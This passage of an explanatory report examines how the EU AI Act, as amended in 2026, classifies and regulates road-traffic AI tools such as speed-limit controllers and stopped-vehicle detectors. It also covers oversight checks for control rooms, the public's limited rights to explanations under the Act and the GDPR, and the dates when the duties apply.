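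Drivers without a dashcam may find it hard to get the records they need. National Highways refused, on law-enforcement grounds, a request for information on how the signs and cameras had operated at a particular place and time on the A1. The Information Commissioner upheld the refusal on 16 December 2025, the day after National Highways announced the fault, according to the ICO's *National Highways (formerly Highways England Company Limited)* (2025). An authority could avoid such requests by giving every accused driver the sign's log for the minute before the alleged offence, along with the photograph.

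## What the EU AI Act requires of road traffic systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in every member state and will soon require road authorities there to check some of their prediction tools. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. An authority that commissions its own speed-limit software can be both. The systems in England, Tennessee and Queensland are not used in the EU, so the Act does not cover them, but they show what its duties would mean in practice.

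### When a traffic tool is high-risk

The main duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, so an authority first has to know whether its tool is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The learned speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24 would therefore count as AI, but the rule-based algorithm they replaced probably would not, even though both controlled the same signs.

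The second point of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers safety components used in managing and operating road traffic, in digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of the relevant note, lawmakers included these because a failure could endanger people's lives and health on a large scale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now covers any component that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material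 and technical documents, so a buyer should read all three.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, narrow the high-risk category in two ways. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a critical entity, meaning one that a member state has formally identified as providing an essential service. A supplier may not know whether its customer is a critical entity, because the status can be confidential. The Commission says the customer can demand compliance in the contract without giving the reason.

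The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the July amendment. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software company Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

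### Four tools tested against the definition

This table assumes that a critical entity uses each tool and that the tool is an AI system.

| Tool | Closest match in the draft guidelines | Amended definition | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit controller | Software that adjusts traffic lights: high-risk | Intended to prevent crashes | High-risk |
| Stopped-vehicle detector | Software that warns a power-grid control centre: not high-risk | Intended to protect people in and near stopped vehicles | Disputed, probably high-risk |
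| Congestion forecast | Analysis of traffic flow: not high-risk | Performance optimisation | Not high-risk unless it controls signs or signals |
| Bus arrival display | Informational tools in general: not high-risk | User assistance | Not high-risk |

The stopped-vehicle detector is hard to classify. A stationary car endangers people but seldom damages the road, so a detector may not meet the draft's test of physical integrity. In the power-grid example, software predicts an outage and an operator decides what to do. The European Commission considers this low-risk because the warning is one of several precautions and only adds to the operator's options. A supplier could make the same argument about a detector whose operators also have cameras and a queue-detection system.

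But a missed vehicle can lead to a death within minutes, and the English radar does more than inform operators, since it lights a warning sign without waiting for them. The European Commission is also inconsistent about power grids. It lists a tool that detects anomalies to support operators' decisions about grid stability as high-risk, and an almost identical tool as not high-risk. Elsewhere in the draft it states that human involvement has no effect on classification, although the grid example depends partly on the operator. (It even lists a translation tool for transport staff as high-risk, which makes it odd to leave out a detector of stationary cars.)

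A detector intended to protect stranded drivers fits the amended definition well, and that definition is law, while the draft is only guidance. An authority buying such a detector should therefore assume that it is high-risk. Even if that assumption is wrong, the authority would have needed the same documents and tests.

The congestion forecast could become high-risk without any change to its code. If an authority connects it to the speed-limit signs, the European Commission would assess the forecast and the sign controller as one system. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a tool's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The original supplier then has to hand over technical documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Staff can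 easily find a new purpose for a tool. Tennessee's operators, for example, treat an unexpected drop in the speed limits as an incident alert.

### Why cars come under vehicle-approval law

The AI Act applies differently to most AI inside a vehicle, such as automatic braking. EU law already requires new types of vehicle to be approved before sale, and the Act lists the vehicle-approval laws in Section B of its Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by that section, and they do not include the duties to inform deployers, allow human oversight and declare accuracy.

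These requirements are supposed to reach vehicles indirectly. *Chapter XIII* of the Act, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman, amends other EU laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. Aviation has a similar arrangement. The indirect route means carmakers don't have to prove the same thing to two sets of officials, but a duty to take the requirements into account is weaker than a duty to comply with them, and the timing depends on when the Commission revises the vehicle rules.

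Drivers also won't become deployers under the vehicle rules. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so a private motorist has no duty to monitor the car's software and no right to the information a deployer receives. A bus company is a professional user, but the deployer duties would still not apply to its buses' braking systems, because those fall under Section B.

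### From legal duties to control-room checks

The 2026 amendment left Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 unchanged. Article 13 lists what the provider must tell the deployer, and Article 14 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. All four are general, so a control room has to turn them into specific pass-or-fail tests for a tool. The times and test methods in the right-hand column are suggestions, not legal requirements.

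| Duty | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Article 13: state the expected accuracy and what may reduce it | The instructions give the detection rate, false discovery rate and detection time, with separate figures for night, fog and heavy traffic |
| Article 13: let deployers interpret the output | Operators can explain what each of ten recorded alerts means and what they would do next |
| Article 14: let overseers notice faults | When a tester disconnects a sensor, the operator's screen shows the fault within a minute |
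| Article 14: keep overseers aware of automation bias | Supervisors put known errors into training sessions and count how many the operators accept |
| Article 14: let overseers override an output | An operator can change one sign within 30 seconds without calling the supplier |
| Article 14: let overseers stop the system safely | After a practice shutdown, every sign shows what the authority had planned |
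| Article 15: perform consistently and cope with errors | Staff repeat the acceptance test on every road each year, and feed the tool faulty readings |
| Article 26: assign oversight to trained people with authority | Each shift's roster names someone who may switch the tool off |
| Article 26: keep the system's logs for at least six months | Staff can retrieve the inputs, output and any override for a random minute five months ago |

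Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. The provider has to declare the level and the relevant metrics in the instructions. A supplier might try to meet this duty with an overall accuracy figure, which is almost useless to an operator, so the authority should name the metrics in its contract. It should also ask for results for each road, since England's radar met its targets nationally but missed them on some stretches of motorway.

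The Tennessee system would have difficulty passing the override check because its developers describe no control for a single sign. Article 14 requires oversight measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so a provider might argue that letting operators lower the maximum limit is enough. That would correct a sign showing too high a limit, but when a faulty radar unit has pulled the limits down, the operator needs to raise one.

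Stopping a tool may also be more dangerous than leaving it on. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think a system presents a serious risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. But if a fault halved a stopped-vehicle detector's detection rate to 45%, switching it off would reduce the rate to zero. The road authority therefore needs a substitute ready, such as the lower speed limits and extra patrols that National Highways used when its cameras failed in 2025.

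The deployer must also report serious incidents, including any death caused directly or indirectly by an incident or malfunction of the system. It is unclear whether an ordinary missed detection would count. If the detection rate given in the instructions is 85%, the provider could argue that a detector that misses 15 vehicles in 100 is working as declared. An authority could avoid this argument by reporting every serious crash that follows a missed detection, and its reports would show whether the declared rate is good enough.

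Six months of logs may not be enough. National Highways needed records going back to 2021 to trace its speed-camera fault. An authority should keep logs for at least as long as someone can challenge a penalty or bring a claim after a crash.

Article 13 also covers how well a tool works for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". For a crossing that detects pedestrians, a buyer should insist on separate results for children, wheelchair users and people with canes. Disability is sensitive personal data, which has made such tests legally awkward. Article 4a, added in 2026 to address this, lets providers and deployers process sensitive data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where other data would not be enough. The article allows these tests but does not require them.

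### What the public does not get

All of these duties concern organisations and their staff. The Act gives people on the road much less, because it makes three exceptions for critical infrastructure.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's consolidated text, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using high-risk systems, but it excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III, which covers road traffic. Where the right applies, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

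Article 27 also excludes road traffic systems. It requires public bodies, among others, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They have to identify which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The 2026 amendment simplified this assessment but kept the exclusion. Under Article 49, road traffic systems go on a national register, while most other high-risk systems go into an EU database with a public section.

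There are reasonable arguments for these exceptions. A speed of 40 shown on a sign to thousands of drivers is not a decision about any one of them, so few people would qualify for an explanation. A public register of which software protects which tunnel could help someone plan an attack. Road authorities also have limited staff, and assessments would leave them less time to test the detector.

However, the exception matters only when traffic tools make decisions about individuals, because Article 86 wouldn't otherwise apply to them. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a traffic control system that can give some road users priority over others. If an authority used such a system to decide which disabled drivers' vehicles got priority at signals, a rejected driver might have good reason to ask why. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026),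 from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people must always be able to get a meaningful explanation, because otherwise they cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions.

The security argument is also weaker than it seems, because lawmakers could have treated traffic systems like police and border systems, which also involve secrets. Article 49 provides a non-public section of the EU database for those systems, and the Act does not exclude them from the fundamental-rights assessment.

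Losing the right to an explanation probably does most road users little harm, but the lack of a required assessment is harder to defend. An assessment would make an authority consider whom a tool might fail before installing it, which is what matters to a child or a cane user at an automated crossing. An authority can still do the assessment voluntarily and publish the parts that don't endanger security.

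The public keeps a few protections. Under Article 26, a deployer whose high-risk system makes or supports decisions about people has to tell them. Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces it. Under Article 77, as amended, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get a system's documentation through that authority when they need it for their work. An equality body could therefore investigate a crossing that fails disabled people, even though those people have no right to the documents.

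### The data-protection route

A person whom a system identifies may also be able to get an explanation under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first. Article 86 excludes road traffic systems, but this does not affect the GDPR right.

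In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided what such an explanation must contain, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula, or a description of every step of the calculation, would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result.

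That suggestion amounts to a contrastive explanation. If software automatically refuses a driver a permit for a low-traffic zone, the driver can see what to check and correct from the message "Your application failed because our records show your address as 40 metres outside the zone", unlike from a feature attribution that gives address a weight of 0.7. Under the ruling, an operator that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

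The GDPR right to an explanation might not cover a fine that follows human review, as in Queensland, because the decision is not fully automated. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, the model's output could count as an automated decision if reviewers approve nearly every flagged image, but probably not if they reject many. If the police process the photographs to prosecute a crime, a separate directive applies, and its right of access does not include the same duty to explain the logic.

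The right also applies only when there is a decision about a person whose data the system processed. A pedestrian whom a crossing failed to detect has received no decision, and the software may hold no data about them. They would have to rely on the operator's logs, and on an investigator or court willing to obtain those logs.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

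| System | Date |
|---|---|
| New road traffic tools under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Tools already on the market by then, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other tools already on the market by then | After a significant change in design |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

December 2027 is therefore the main date for control rooms. The August 2028 date has little direct effect on cars, because vehicle-approval law will set their requirements.

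The rule for existing tools applies to every unit of a design, including units sold later. A supplier that sells its first detector of a given design in 2026 may keep selling that design after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. A public road authority that buys one in 2029 might have to wait until August 2030 for the information required by Article 13. A private motorway company could wait indefinitely if the design never changes. Either could avoid the delay by putting the requirements into its contract.

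The exemption is harder to apply to software that changes often, like Tennessee's speed-limit controllers. A new version with a significantly different design would lose the exemption, but the amendment does not specify whether retraining the same network on newer data counts as such a change. An authority should ask its supplier for a written answer before each release.

One duty already applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, including those used for congestion forecasts and bus displays. Since February 2025, they have had to attend to their staff's knowledge of AI. The European Union softened this duty in 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, considering the people on whom the system is used, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.
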